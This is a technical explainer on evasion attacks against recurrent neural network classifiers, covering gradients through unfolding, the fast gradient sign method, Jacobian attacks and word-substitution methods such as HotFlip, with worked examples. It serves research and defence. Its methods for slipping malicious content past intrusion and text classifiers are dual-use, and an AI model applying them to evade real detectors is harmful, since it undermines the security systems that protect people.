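# Evasion attacks on recurrent neural networks: adversarial sequences and grey-box attackers

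## Recurrent classifiers and what it means to evade them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its result at each step into the next. The sequence may be the words of a film review, the readings of a sensor or the entries in an event log. A recurrent classifier is an RNN that assigns the sequence a label, such as "positive review" or "attack traffic". An evasion attack changes the input to a trained classifier so that the classifier assigns the wrong label.

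Evasion attacks predate their use against RNNs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to fool neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change of input moves the output most. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) then adapted these methods from image classifiers to RNNs in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*.

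### The recurrence

The simplest RNN has one hidden unit, and its whole memory is a single number. At step t the unit computes

h(t) = tanh(w h(t−1) + u x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at that step and h(t−1) is the value from the previous step. Training sets the weights w and u and the offset b. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The result h(t) is the hidden state, which carries information about the inputs so far. Practical networks have tens or hundreds of hidden units, so h, x and b become vectors and w and u become matrices, but the equation keeps the same form.

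The network uses the same w, u and b at every step, so it can handle sequences of different lengths. Since h(3) is computed from h(2), and h(2) from h(1), the last state depends on the entire input. Unfolding the loop, which means writing it out as one copy of the network per step, makes this dependence explicit.

With w = 0.5, u = 1, b = 0 and a starting state of 0, the input sequence 1, 0, 0 produces hidden states of 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18. The first input still affects the third state, but at about a quarter of its original strength. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the general rule that later elements of a sequence are likely to affect the final state more than earlier ones, unless the network is designed to counter this.

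The usual classifier predicts a class from only the last hidden state. Sunil and Balasingam (2026) give the standard steps in *An Objective Performance Evaluation of the LSTM Networks in Time Series Classification*. A final layer turns the last hidden state into one score per class, y = W h(T) + c, where T is the length of the sequence. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^y by the sum of e^y over all classes, and the classifier picks the class with the largest probability. Papernot and colleagues' review classifier instead averages over the steps before the softmax, which is called mean pooling. In the example above, the average is 0.43 while the last state is 0.18, because the average counts the early 1 again at every step where it still affects the state.

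Some detectors have no attack class. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learn only from normal car traffic, either to predict the next message or to reconstruct a sequence of messages. The detector flags an anomaly when the network's error exceeds a threshold, so an attacker evades it by keeping the error below that threshold.

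### Gates and embeddings

The plain unit overwrites its state at every step, so how much old information survives depends on w. This also hampers training because the derivative that links an early input to an error at the end tends to shrink towards zero as the sequence grows, so the network learns little about long-range patterns. Gated units ease the problem. A gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from the current input and the previous state.

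The long short-term memory unit (LSTM) keeps a separate memory cell c(t) with the update

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) c̃(t)

where c̃(t) is candidate content, which the unit computes much as a plain unit computes its state. The forget gate f scales what the cell already holds and the input gate i scales what enters it. An output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does without the separate cell:

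h(t) = (1 − z(t)) h(t−1) + z(t) h̃(t)

In a GRU, a single update gate z sets the mix of the old state and the new candidate h̃, and a reset gate can keep the old state out of the candidate. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, compared plain, LSTM and GRU networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters. On the longer of two speech datasets, the average error on unseen recordings (a negative log-probability, so lower is better) was 7.62 for the plain network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. The LSTM had the lowest error on the other speech dataset. All three performed similarly on music, and the comparison did not establish whether the LSTM or the GRU was better overall.

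It is less clear whether gates help against an attacker. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) credits the LSTM with built-in noise filtering, since the forget gate can discard content and the input gate can block it. But the gates' values depend on the input, part of which the attacker controls. A forget gate that stays near 1 will carry an altered early value almost intact to the end of the sequence, and an altered step can also change how much the network keeps from earlier steps.

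A recurrent network can take sensor readings directly because they are numbers, but it must first replace each word, system call or type of log entry with a vector, called its embedding. The embedding layer is a lookup table with one row per symbol, and training adjusts the rows along with the other weights. Papernot and colleagues used a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, plus one special entry for all other words, and gave each entry 128 coordinates. Only about 10,000 points in this continuous 128-dimensional space correspond to text a person could type, so an attacker who can change only the text can replace one point with another but cannot make small changes to individual coordinates.

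### Where recurrent classifiers are in use

Transformers, which relate all positions in a sequence at once, have displaced RNNs in most language work. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) calls LSTMs and GRUs the workhorse of sequence modelling in the 2010s, and they are still used where data arrive as a stream and hardware is limited. *TinyDéjàVu* (2025), a study of neural networks on microcontrollers, lists them beside convolutional networks and transformers as current tools for sensor data. Many recent designs are for network intrusion detection. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) surveys detectors that carry a hidden state from one flow record (a short statistical summary of one connection) to the next, which helps them detect attacks whose traces are spread over many connections. *A Hybrid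 CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) applies the idea to renewable energy grids, with a 128-unit LSTM that reads ten consecutive flows. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) pairs a GRU that reads 16 records with a small decision tree to detect floods of traffic in industrial networks. On a Siemens industrial gateway in a testbed, the pair takes 2.9 milliseconds per window and uses 31 megabytes of memory.

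An LSTM detector does not necessarily read a history of inputs. The LSTM in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* receives its 30 features as a sequence of length one, so no state carries over from an earlier step. An attack on it is in effect an attack on a feed-forward network (one without a loop). *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) uses an LSTM for car networks that splits each message into two segments and resets its state before the next message, so tampering with one message cannot affect the classification of another. Alemayehu and colleagues reset their GRU's state to zero for every window, partly to limit the influence of any single flow. How far the effect of an altered step can extend depends on such choices as much as on the type of unit.

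Recurrent models are also not always the most accurate option. Sunil and Balasingam tested an LSTM on simulated signals for which they could compute the best achievable accuracy. When the two classes differed only in measurement noise, the LSTM's accuracy levelled off below that limit, even with longer sequences or more training data. Alemayehu and colleagues found that an unconstrained decision tree beat their hybrid on two benchmarks. El Mahdaouy and colleagues add that random splits of training and test data have inflated many published scores in intrusion detection. A detector reported to be 99 per cent accurate before an attack may therefore have been less accurate on live traffic, even without the attack.

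### Evasion and poisoning

NIST separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker alters only the samples that the trained model classifies. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker who controls some of the training data, or the model's parameters, makes the model learn the wrong thing. For example, rewording a fraudulent message until a filter passes it is evasion, while slipping mislabelled messages into the filter's training set is poisoning. A backdoor attack needs both kinds of access, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and then shows the same pattern to the deployed model.

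An evasion attack leaves the weights and training data unchanged, so a defender who inspects them will find no sign of tampering.

### The smallest change that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the problem its standard form for neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Let f(x) be the class that the model assigns to input x. In the version that Papernot and colleagues use, the attacker looks for the change z that solves

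minimise ‖z‖ subject to f(x + z) ≠ f(x)

where ‖z‖ measures the size of the change. When x is a sequence, x + z is an adversarial sequence. Szegedy and colleagues required a particular wrong label, f(x + z) = l, and also required the result to remain a valid image.

Finding the exact minimum is generally intractable because a neural network's output is a complicated, non-convex function of its input. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the hard constraint with a penalty. They minimised c‖z‖ + loss(x + z, l), where the loss is small when the model assigns label l, and searched for a value of the constant c that produced the wrong label with little distortion. This method is approximate, so a failed search does not prove that no adversarial input exists nearby.

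Some RNNs produce a sequence instead of a class, for example a forecast of electricity demand for each of the next ten hours. Such a model has no label to flip. Papernot and colleagues generalise the problem by letting the attacker choose a desired output sequence y* and a tolerance Δ:

minimise ‖z‖ subject to ‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ

An attacker might want a low forecast for hour eight and ordinary forecasts for the other hours. The tolerance sets how closely the output must match these targets.

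### Budgets, goals and knowledge

An attack can also be defined by fixing the amount of change and finding the worst result it can produce. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that goes back to 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) let the attacker minimise the classifier's score for "malicious" while staying within a maximum distance d_max of the original sample. This maximum is the perturbation budget. They argue that an input that barely crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to get the input misclassified with high confidence.

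Limiting how much an attacker may change an input requires a way to measure the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses three measures from the image literature: the number of components changed (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2) and the largest change to any one component (L∞). For sequences, Papernot and colleagues suggest counting the steps altered.

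The choice of distance measure affects which attack looks smallest. Suppose the one-unit network from earlier outputs "up" when its last state is positive, so that it classifies the sequence 1, 0, 0 as "up". Lowering the last input by 0.19 flips the output, while an attacker who can change only the first input has to lower it by more than 1. Counted in steps, the two attacks are the same size, since each changes one step. Spreading the change over all three steps reduces its Euclidean length to about 0.17, and a uniform shift of about 0.12 per step also works, but both of these alter the whole sequence.

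However the size of a change is measured, a small change can still alter an input's correct label. This is rarely a problem with images, since a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a car into something else. In text, though, deleting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. Security data add other restrictions. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot freely remove content from a malicious PDF file, and they express such limits as extra constraints, for instance that a given feature may only increase. In Longari and colleagues' work on cars, the altered messages must evade the detector and still serve their malicious purpose.

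In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to output one particular wrong class, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these error-specific and error-generic attacks. The two are the same when there are only two classes.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and architecture, as well as the training data and the hyperparameters (the settings the designer fixed before training). A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker is between the two and knows part of what defines the model.

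## How gradients are computed through the recurrence

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient from the classifier's weights. For a feed-forward network, the attacker uses the chain rule, starting at the output and multiplying derivatives layer by layer back to the input. The rule needs an order in which each quantity depends only on earlier ones. A diagram of an RNN seems to have no such order, because an arrow leads from the hidden unit back to itself. According to Papernot and colleagues, earlier work on gradient attacks had left this difficulty for later.

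### Unfolding

The loop exists in the diagram but not in the calculation. The hidden state at step 3 depends on the one at step 2, which is a different number. For three inputs and a starting state of 0, unfolding gives

h(3) = tanh(w tanh(w tanh(u x(1) + b) + u x(2) + b) + u x(3) + b)

This is an ordinary feed-forward formula with three layers. Unlike a typical image classifier, it takes a new input at each layer and uses the same weights in every layer.

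Papernot and colleagues (2016) trace unfolding to work from 1988 and 1989. It is the usual way to train RNNs, where it is called backpropagation through time. Training differentiates the error with respect to the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the inputs. The attacker's calculation is slightly simpler because each input enters only one copy of the unit, whereas a weight appears in every copy and its derivative is a sum over all of them.

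### One factor per step

The derivative of tanh(a) is 1 − tanh²(a). A small change in the previous state therefore changes the new state by w(1 − h(t)²) times as much, and a small change in the current input changes it by u(1 − h(t)²) times as much. An early input x(s) can reach the final state h(T) only by way of h(s), h(s+1) and so on, so the chain rule multiplies the factors along that route:

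∂h(T)/∂x(s) = u(1 − h(s)²) × w(1 − h(s+1)²) × … × w(1 − h(T)²)

The gradient with respect to an input k steps before the end contains k factors of the recurrent weight w. In a network with many hidden units, these factors are matrices, and the gradient of a class score includes one more factor for the step from the last hidden state to the score.

Take the same unit as before, with w = 0.5, u = 1 and b = 0, and let the sign of h(3) decide the class. The input 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 produces the states 0.197, −0.001 and 0.291, so the class is "positive". The derivatives of h(3), starting from the last input, are

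- third input: 1 − 0.291² = 0.915
- second input: 0.915 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.001²) = 0.458
- first input: 0.458 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.197²) = 0.220

Raising the third input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.009, while the same change to the first input raises it by about 0.002.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack that uses these derivatives is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for feed-forward networks. It makes one move:

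x* = x + ε sgn(∇c)

Here c is the cost, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and ∇c is its gradient with respect to the input. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each component, so every component of the input moves by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the cost. Papernot and colleagues point out that the formula still applies to networks with recurrent connections, as long as the cost is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used it on a deep Boltzmann machine, a network with recurrent connections that classifies inputs of fixed size.

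In the example, the loss for the correct label rises as h(3) falls. All three derivatives of h(3) are positive, so the attack lowers every input. With ε = 0.2, the new sequence is 0, −0.3, 0.1, the last state is −0.046 and the predicted class changes. A linear estimate from the derivatives gives a last state of 0.291 − 0.2 × (0.220 + 0.458 + 0.915) = −0.028. The estimate is slightly off because tanh is curved, so the derivatives change as the inputs change.

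Lowering only the last input by 0.2 leaves the output at 0.099, and the class does not change. To flip the class by changing a single input, an attacker would have to lower the last input by 0.30 or the second by 0.69. Lowering only the first input cannot flip the class, because h(3) stays at about 0.03 even when h(1) reaches its limit of −1. Lowering all three inputs together by 0.17 each is enough. An attacker who may change only one step should choose the last one here, but an attacker whose limit is the size of the change at each step should change all three.

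### The Jacobian

The second method that Papernot and colleagues adapted keeps a separate derivative for every pair of input and output. This table is the Jacobian, which they also call the forward derivative. If the example network outputs its hidden state at each step, its Jacobian is

| | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(1) | 0.961 | 0.481 | 0.220 |
| x(2) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.458 |
| x(3) | 0 | 0 | 0.915 |

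The zeros are there because an input cannot affect earlier outputs. A classifier that uses only the last state needs only the last column.

The whole table is useful when the network outputs a sequence and the attacker wants to change one part of it. The attacker looks for inputs with a large derivative in the column of the chosen output and small derivatives in the other columns. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a small RNN trained on 100 synthetic sequences of ten steps, in which the output followed the input with a delay of one or two steps. To alter one value at output step 5 and another at step 8, they made large changes to only two input values, at steps 4 and 6, which matches the delay. They showed one example and left a quantitative evaluation for later.

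For a classifier with two classes, one column of the Jacobian is enough, since lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other. Papernot and colleagues differentiate the softmax's input scores rather than its output probabilities because this is more numerically stable. When a class has probability 0.9999, the derivative of that probability with respect to the class's own score is only about 0.0001, even if the score responds strongly to the input. They also used the Jacobian in their attack on movie reviews, where it gave a direction for changing each word's embedding but did not determine which word to substitute.

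### Vanishing and exploding gradients

In the example network, each additional step between an input and the output multiplies the derivative by at most 0.5, since 1 − h² is never more than 1. The derivative for an input 20 steps before the end is therefore less than one millionth. Because of this effect, called the vanishing gradient, an attacker's small changes to early inputs have little effect on the output of a classifier that uses only the last state.

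When gradients vanish, an attacker who uses the Jacobian to rank the steps by sensitivity will pick late ones. The sign method discards the size of the derivative, so it changes early inputs by as much as late ones. It stops working on early inputs only when the computer rounds the derivative to zero, which happens in 32-bit arithmetic after about 150 steps if each step halves the derivative.

If w is 1.5, the factors can be greater than 1 and the gradient can explode. If all 30 inputs in a sequence are zero, the derivative of the last state with respect to the first input is 1.5²⁹, or about 128,000. Since the state always stays between −1 and 1, this derivative is accurate only for minute changes in the input. A first input of 0.001, followed by zeros, sends the state to about 0.86, where it settles, and a first input of −0.001 sends it to about −0.86, so the first step decides the class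 in this network.

The gradient can hide this. Near 0.86 each factor is only 0.39, so the product shrinks again once the state has settled. At a first input of 0.001, the derivative after 30 steps is about 0.01. An attacker who extrapolated from it would conclude that flipping the class takes a change of more than 80, when a little over 0.001 is enough. This is the problem of poor conditioning: the gradient is exact, but it holds over so small a neighbourhood that it is a bad guide to the effect of a larger change. (The sign method would succeed here, because the direction is still right.)

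*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) gives a general upper bound on how far a disturbance can push the hidden state from its normal course. The bound grows exponentially with the influence of each state on the next, but only linearly with the influence of the inputs. In the one-unit network, doubling u roughly doubles the effect of a small change, but doubling w can double it again at every later step. Deka and colleagues note that bounds of this kind are usually loose.

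### What gates and pooling change

In an LSTM with its gates held fixed, the derivative of a late value of the memory cell with respect to an early one is the product of the forget gate values in between. If each value is 0.99, 37 per cent of the derivative survives 100 steps, and if each is 0.9, about 0.003 per cent survives. An altered input can also affect the cell by changing the gates. How sensitive a gated network is to early steps therefore depends on its weights and on the particular sequence.

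Pooling has a more predictable effect. Mean pooling gives every step a short route to the output. In the example, the average is 0.162, and its derivatives are the row averages from the table above: 0.554 for the first input, 0.486 for the second and 0.305 for the third. The order of influence has reversed, because the first input affects three states and the last input affects only one. Lowering only the first input by 0.28 now flips the class, while the last input has to fall by 0.50. In a longer sequence the row sums level off, so all inputs except the last few have about the same influence.

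Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, measured this difference on film reviews. They used bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text once in each direction, so both ends of a review are close to the output and the middle is far from it. After 500 training reviews, the gradient with respect to the hidden state fell to about 10⁻⁶ in the middle of the review without pooling, but was almost the same at every position with pooling. The gradient in the unpooled network recovered slowly with more training. When a network trained on 1,000 reviews reached 95 per cent accuracy on its training data, the gradient in the middle was still only about 0.005 of that at the end.

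### Sensitivity by position

A network can depend on a step even when the derivative at that step is small. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on artificial series of 100 steps, which were pure noise apart from one informative block. The LSTM classified every test series correctly when the block was in the last 30 steps, 98.6 per cent of them when it was in the middle, and only 53.4 per cent, close to guessing, when it was in the first 30. Ismail and colleagues then scored how well the derivatives picked out the informative block, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LSTM's score was 0.019 for the late block and 0.000 for the middle one, even though it must have used the middle block to reach 98.6 per cent accuracy. An attacker who ranked steps by derivative would have missed the steps that determined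 the answer.

In a second test, which used no derivatives, Maini and colleagues replaced words at different positions with an "unknown" symbol and measured how much the network's confidence changed. The unpooled network responded mostly to words near the ends, even in texts of 50 to 60 words, while the pooled networks showed no such bias. They also trained networks on reviews padded at both ends with unrelated Wikipedia sentences, which made up two thirds of the text. Even with 10,000 training reviews, the unpooled network scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while the mean-pooled one scored 84 per cent.

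An unpooled classifier's output barely responds to words in the middle of a text, so changing those words is a poor way to flip its decision. But an attacker who has to get particular content past the classifier, such as a fraudulent request in a long message, can put it in the middle. The claim that adversaries can easily attack the middle of a text is therefore true only of this second kind of attack.

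Some recent sequence models have a recurrence that is linear in the state, and for these the bias towards late inputs has been proved. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) study models that multiply each component of the state by a number between 0 and 1 at every step. They prove that within one layer the influence of an input decays at least exponentially with its distance from the output, even when the multipliers depend on the input, as in the language model architecture Mamba. They also fed small images to the models as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added random noise to part of each sequence. Noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 per cent, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 66 per cent. A transformer showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 58 to 54 per cent when the noise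 was at the end and to 45 per cent when it was at the start. The size of the effect varied a good deal between recurrent models, and noise at the end cut the accuracy of H3, another state space model, only from 65 to 57 per cent. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) also found, in three Mamba language models, that text at the end of the prompt had the most influence on the next word.

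The advice to attack late steps fails when a network produces an output at every step. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) attacked networks that label each frame of a video, using a convolutional network to process the frames and an RNN to link them. They penalised the attack for each frame it changed, and the changes concentrated in the early frames. This is consistent with the Jacobian, because a change to the first frame can affect every later output, while a change to the last frame affects only one. Altering just the first of 40 frames fooled the network on 59.7 per cent of test videos, the first four on 91.8 per cent and the first eight on all of them. But changing fewer frames required larger changes, and in one of their examples the effect had worn off by the last four frames. Wei and colleagues also found LSTMs and GRUs easier to fool than a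 plain RNN. When the attacker knew the model, the success rate was 100 per cent for the gated networks and 95.2 per cent for the plain RNN. They attribute this to the longer memory of gated networks, which carries a change further.

When a detector processes a stream in overlapping windows, each record is last in some window and first in a later one, so the attacker cannot keep it in an insensitive position in every window.

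### Whether recurrence prevents differentiation

Unfolding gives the exact gradient of a recurrent network, but some later work still treats the loop as a barrier. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) propose a gradient-free attack on recurrent classifiers of time series. They justify it partly by saying that the cyclical computation of an RNN "prevents direct model differentiation". For this they cite Papernot and colleagues, who describe the problem and then solve it by unfolding.

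The experiments in *TSFool* also count against the claim. Wang, Du and colleagues compared their method with six gradient-based white-box attacks, using LSTM classifiers on ten data sets. The average success rates of these attacks ranged from 70 to 84 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for *TSFool*. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 72 per cent of the time and took 0.0018 seconds per series, less than a tenth of the time *TSFool* needed.

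The averages may understate the gradient attacks. On ECG200, a two-class set of heartbeat recordings, the classifier was 74 per cent accurate before any attack, and the gradient attack DeepFool's success rate was also 74 per cent. If success meant a wrong label after the attack, an attack that reversed every prediction would score 74 per cent, because it would also correct the 26 per cent of series that the classifier had got wrong.

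Wang, Du and colleagues argue more convincingly that unfolding is inefficient for long series. Standard backpropagation through time stores the internal values of every step until the backward pass needs them, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Running time does too, and the steps of an ordinary RNN have to run one after another. An attack that takes 100 small moves instead of one repeats the whole calculation 100 times.

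Memory is the easier of these requirements to reduce. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (Gruslys, Munos and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others when needed. For a sequence of 1,000 steps, this uses 95 per cent less memory, takes a third more time and gives the same gradients. The extreme version stores only the inputs and the starting state and recomputes every state from the beginning, which takes about 500,000 forward steps instead of 1,000. An attacker may need the gradient for only one sequence, and so may need less memory than someone training the network, who has to process many long sequences at once.

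Another limitation is that the full gradient requires the full sequence, which an attacker altering a live signal does not yet have. Deka and colleagues therefore differentiate through one step at a time, choosing each change from the current input and hidden state to push the state away from the correct class. Each step takes the same amount of computation, and the attacker does not need to store earlier steps. On a two-unit GRU that distinguished waves by their period, changes of 0.15 per step turned a correct answer with over 95 per cent confidence into a wrong one with over 99 per cent.

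However, an attacker who looks only one step ahead can misjudge which way to change an input. If w in the example network were −0.5, lowering the second state would raise the third. An attacker using the full gradient would therefore raise the second input, while one who pushes every state downwards would lower it and lose part of the effect.

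## Changing words and other discrete symbols

An attacker can apply a gradient step directly to a sensor reading, for instance by changing 0.20 to 0.17, but a review must remain text, and a gradient step from one word's embedding almost never ends on the embedding of another word. Rounding to the nearest word does not solve this, because after a small step the nearest word is usually the original one, and after a large step it may lie in quite a different direction from the step.

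Papernot and colleagues point out that image attacks avoid this difficulty because the conversion from pixels to network inputs is linear and differentiable, so an attacker can translate a change in the inputs back into pixels. For words, the gradient gives only a direction, and the attacker has to search a finite list for a word that lies roughly in that direction.

### Replacing words by matching signs

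Papernot and colleagues' algorithm does this one word at a time. Let x be the review as a list of embeddings, D the dictionary, f the classifier and J the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the embeddings. The attacker computes J by unfolding the network.

1. Record the predicted class, y = f(x).
2. Copy the review to x*.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 6 as long as f(x*) = y.
4. Select a position i in x*.
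5. Find the word z in D that minimises ‖sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J(x)[i, y])‖.
6. Put z at position i.
7. When the class changes, return x*.

Line 5 chooses the replacement word. For each word, J(x)[i, y] contains 128 derivatives, one per coordinate of the embedding. Where the derivative is positive, lowering the coordinate lowers the score of class y, so z should be smaller than the current word there, and where it is negative, z should be larger. In both cases x*[i] − z should have the same sign as the derivative, so the algorithm picks the word z whose signs best match across all coordinates.

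The best match may still be poor. If the 10,000 embeddings were scattered at random, the best would match only about 86 of the 128 signs. Training probably improves the match, since it tends to separate positive words from negative ones. The search also has to skip the word already in place. Its difference from itself is zero in every coordinate, so under a Euclidean norm it would rank ahead of any word that matches fewer than three quarters of the signs.

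Two other details affect the number of changes. Line 4 doesn't specify how to choose the position, and *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes the choice as random. Line 5 uses the Jacobian of the original review x, not the altered review x*, which saves computation but makes the directions less accurate with each replacement.

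Papernot and colleagues tested the algorithm on their LSTM with mean pooling. The network correctly classified all of the roughly 2,000 film reviews it was trained on, but only 78.21 per cent of 500 unseen reviews. The attack changed the predicted class of every training review. It replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13 per cent of the average length of 71.06 words.

All the attacked reviews came from the training set. The 22-point gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the network had partly memorised them, which could bias the result in either direction. The network may give memorised reviews extreme scores, which would make them harder to flip, or it may rely on a few words that happen to appear in them, which would make them easier to flip. Papernot and colleagues give no figure for unseen reviews.

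The algorithm also chooses replacements without regard to meaning. When it replaced "I" with "Excellent" in the negative review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the network classified the review as positive. Most readers would probably still take the sentence as negative, but it is no longer grammatical and contains praise that the reviewer did not write. After nine such replacements in 71 words, the original label may no longer be correct. Papernot and colleagues did not test this on human readers and left grammar and meaning to future work.

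### Why a later measurement was higher

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, a paper on evading malware detectors, compared this algorithm with their own on IMDB film reviews. Both always fooled the classifier. By their count, their own method added 11.25 words per review and Papernot and colleagues' method added 51.25, more than five times the number Papernot and colleagues had originally reported. They describe neither the classifier nor the reviews they used, so readers can only infer why their number for Papernot and colleagues' method is so much higher.

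Review length is the most likely cause. Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon report in *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks* that the IMDB training reviews average 233 words, so the 2,000 reviews in the original experiment must have been unusually short. With mean pooling, each word's share of the average shrinks as the review grows, so the number of replacements needed should rise roughly in proportion to length. At 13 per cent, a 233-word review would need about 30 replacements, which leaves about 20 of the 51 unexplained. Rosenberg and colleagues may have attacked unseen reviews or a network without pooling, or chosen positions differently.

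Anderson and colleagues' version of the attack was less successful than the original. They attacked a 64-unit LSTM on test reviews of up to 250 words, replacing at most 35 words and concentrating on the most recent ones. They picked the word with the largest projection on the gradient's direction, rather than matching signs. The network was 82.24 per cent accurate on the test set and 39.86 per cent accurate on a sample of 291 attacked reviews, so the attack roughly halved its accuracy. A larger limit might have raised the success rate, but the altered text was already unintelligible. For example, "This excellent movie made me cry!" became "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry".

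They also tried a much cruder attack that used no information about the LSTM. It replaced the five words that a simple word-counting classifier associated most strongly with the correct label. This reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 59.36 per cent, so a good part of the drop did not require the gradient.

### Scoring the size of a change

Matching signs ignores how far apart two words are. Take a word with the two-dimensional embedding (0.4, −0.2), and suppose the gradient of the current class's score is (0.5, −1). To lower the score, the first coordinate should fall and the second should rise. The candidates (0.1, 0.3) and (0.39, −0.19) both do this, so the algorithm rates them equally. Multiplying each coordinate's change by its derivative gives the estimated effects:

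- (0.1, 0.3): 0.5 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.5 = −0.65
- (0.39, −0.19): 0.5 × (−0.01) + (−1) × 0.01 = −0.015

The first candidate should lower the score more than forty times as much as the second. The rule can even reject the best word. A third candidate at (0.5, 1.0) has an estimated effect of −1.15, but the rule ranks it below both of the others because its first coordinate moves in the wrong direction. Rounding a gradient step to the nearest candidate works no better, since a sign step of 0.1 leads to (0.3, −0.1), and the nearest of the three candidates is (0.39, −0.19), which would barely lower the score.

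Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, take the size of the change into account. They represent each symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that symbol's place and zeros everywhere else. Swapping symbol a for symbol b removes the 1 at a and puts a 1 at b, so the estimated change in the loss is

∂loss/∂x_b − ∂loss/∂x_a

The embedding layer multiplies the one-hot vector by its table, so the score equals g · (e_b − e_a), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, and e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two symbols. This is the calculation in the example, except that HotFlip looks for the largest increase in the loss rather than the largest fall in a class score.

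One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and simple arithmetic then estimates the effect of every possible word swap. A 71-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary allow about 710,000 swaps, and measuring each one exactly would take a separate run of the network.

The score is still a linear estimate, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing one word with another. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each change. It also uses a beam search, which keeps several of the best partly altered texts at each round, because the change that looks best at first may combine badly with later ones.

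Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on a network that reads characters. A convolutional layer builds a vector for each word from its letters, and a two-layer LSTM reads these vectors in order. The network's task was to sort news articles from AG's News, a standard dataset, into four subjects. HotFlip could change up to 10 per cent of the characters. More than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded, even when success required the network to be at least 90 per cent confident in a wrong answer. When the required confidence was 50 per cent, HotFlip needed to change only 4.18 per cent of the characters on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57 per cent prediction of "World" into a 95 per cent prediction of "Sci/Tech".

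The same score was much less effective on whole words once Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted the swaps. They required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not allow common function words to be replaced. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier was a convolutional network, so the result does not carry over directly to an LSTM, but it shows that the success of word replacement can depend heavily on allowing unsuitable words.

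### Insertions and deletions

Substituting one symbol for another leaves the rest at their original steps, but inserting a symbol shifts every later one. The gradient does not directly measure the effect of an insertion, because the unfolded network has no copy of the unit for the added step.

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of substitutions. Each word has a fixed number of character slots, with blanks at the end. Inserting x into "mood" to make "moxod" changes the third letter from o to x, the fourth from d to o and the fifth from blank to d. The estimated effect of the insertion is the sum of the scores for these three substitutions. A deletion works the same way, with letters moving to the left. Since a long chain could get a high score by including more changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions in the chain. In their experiment,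 about 80 per cent of the operations were plain substitutions, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

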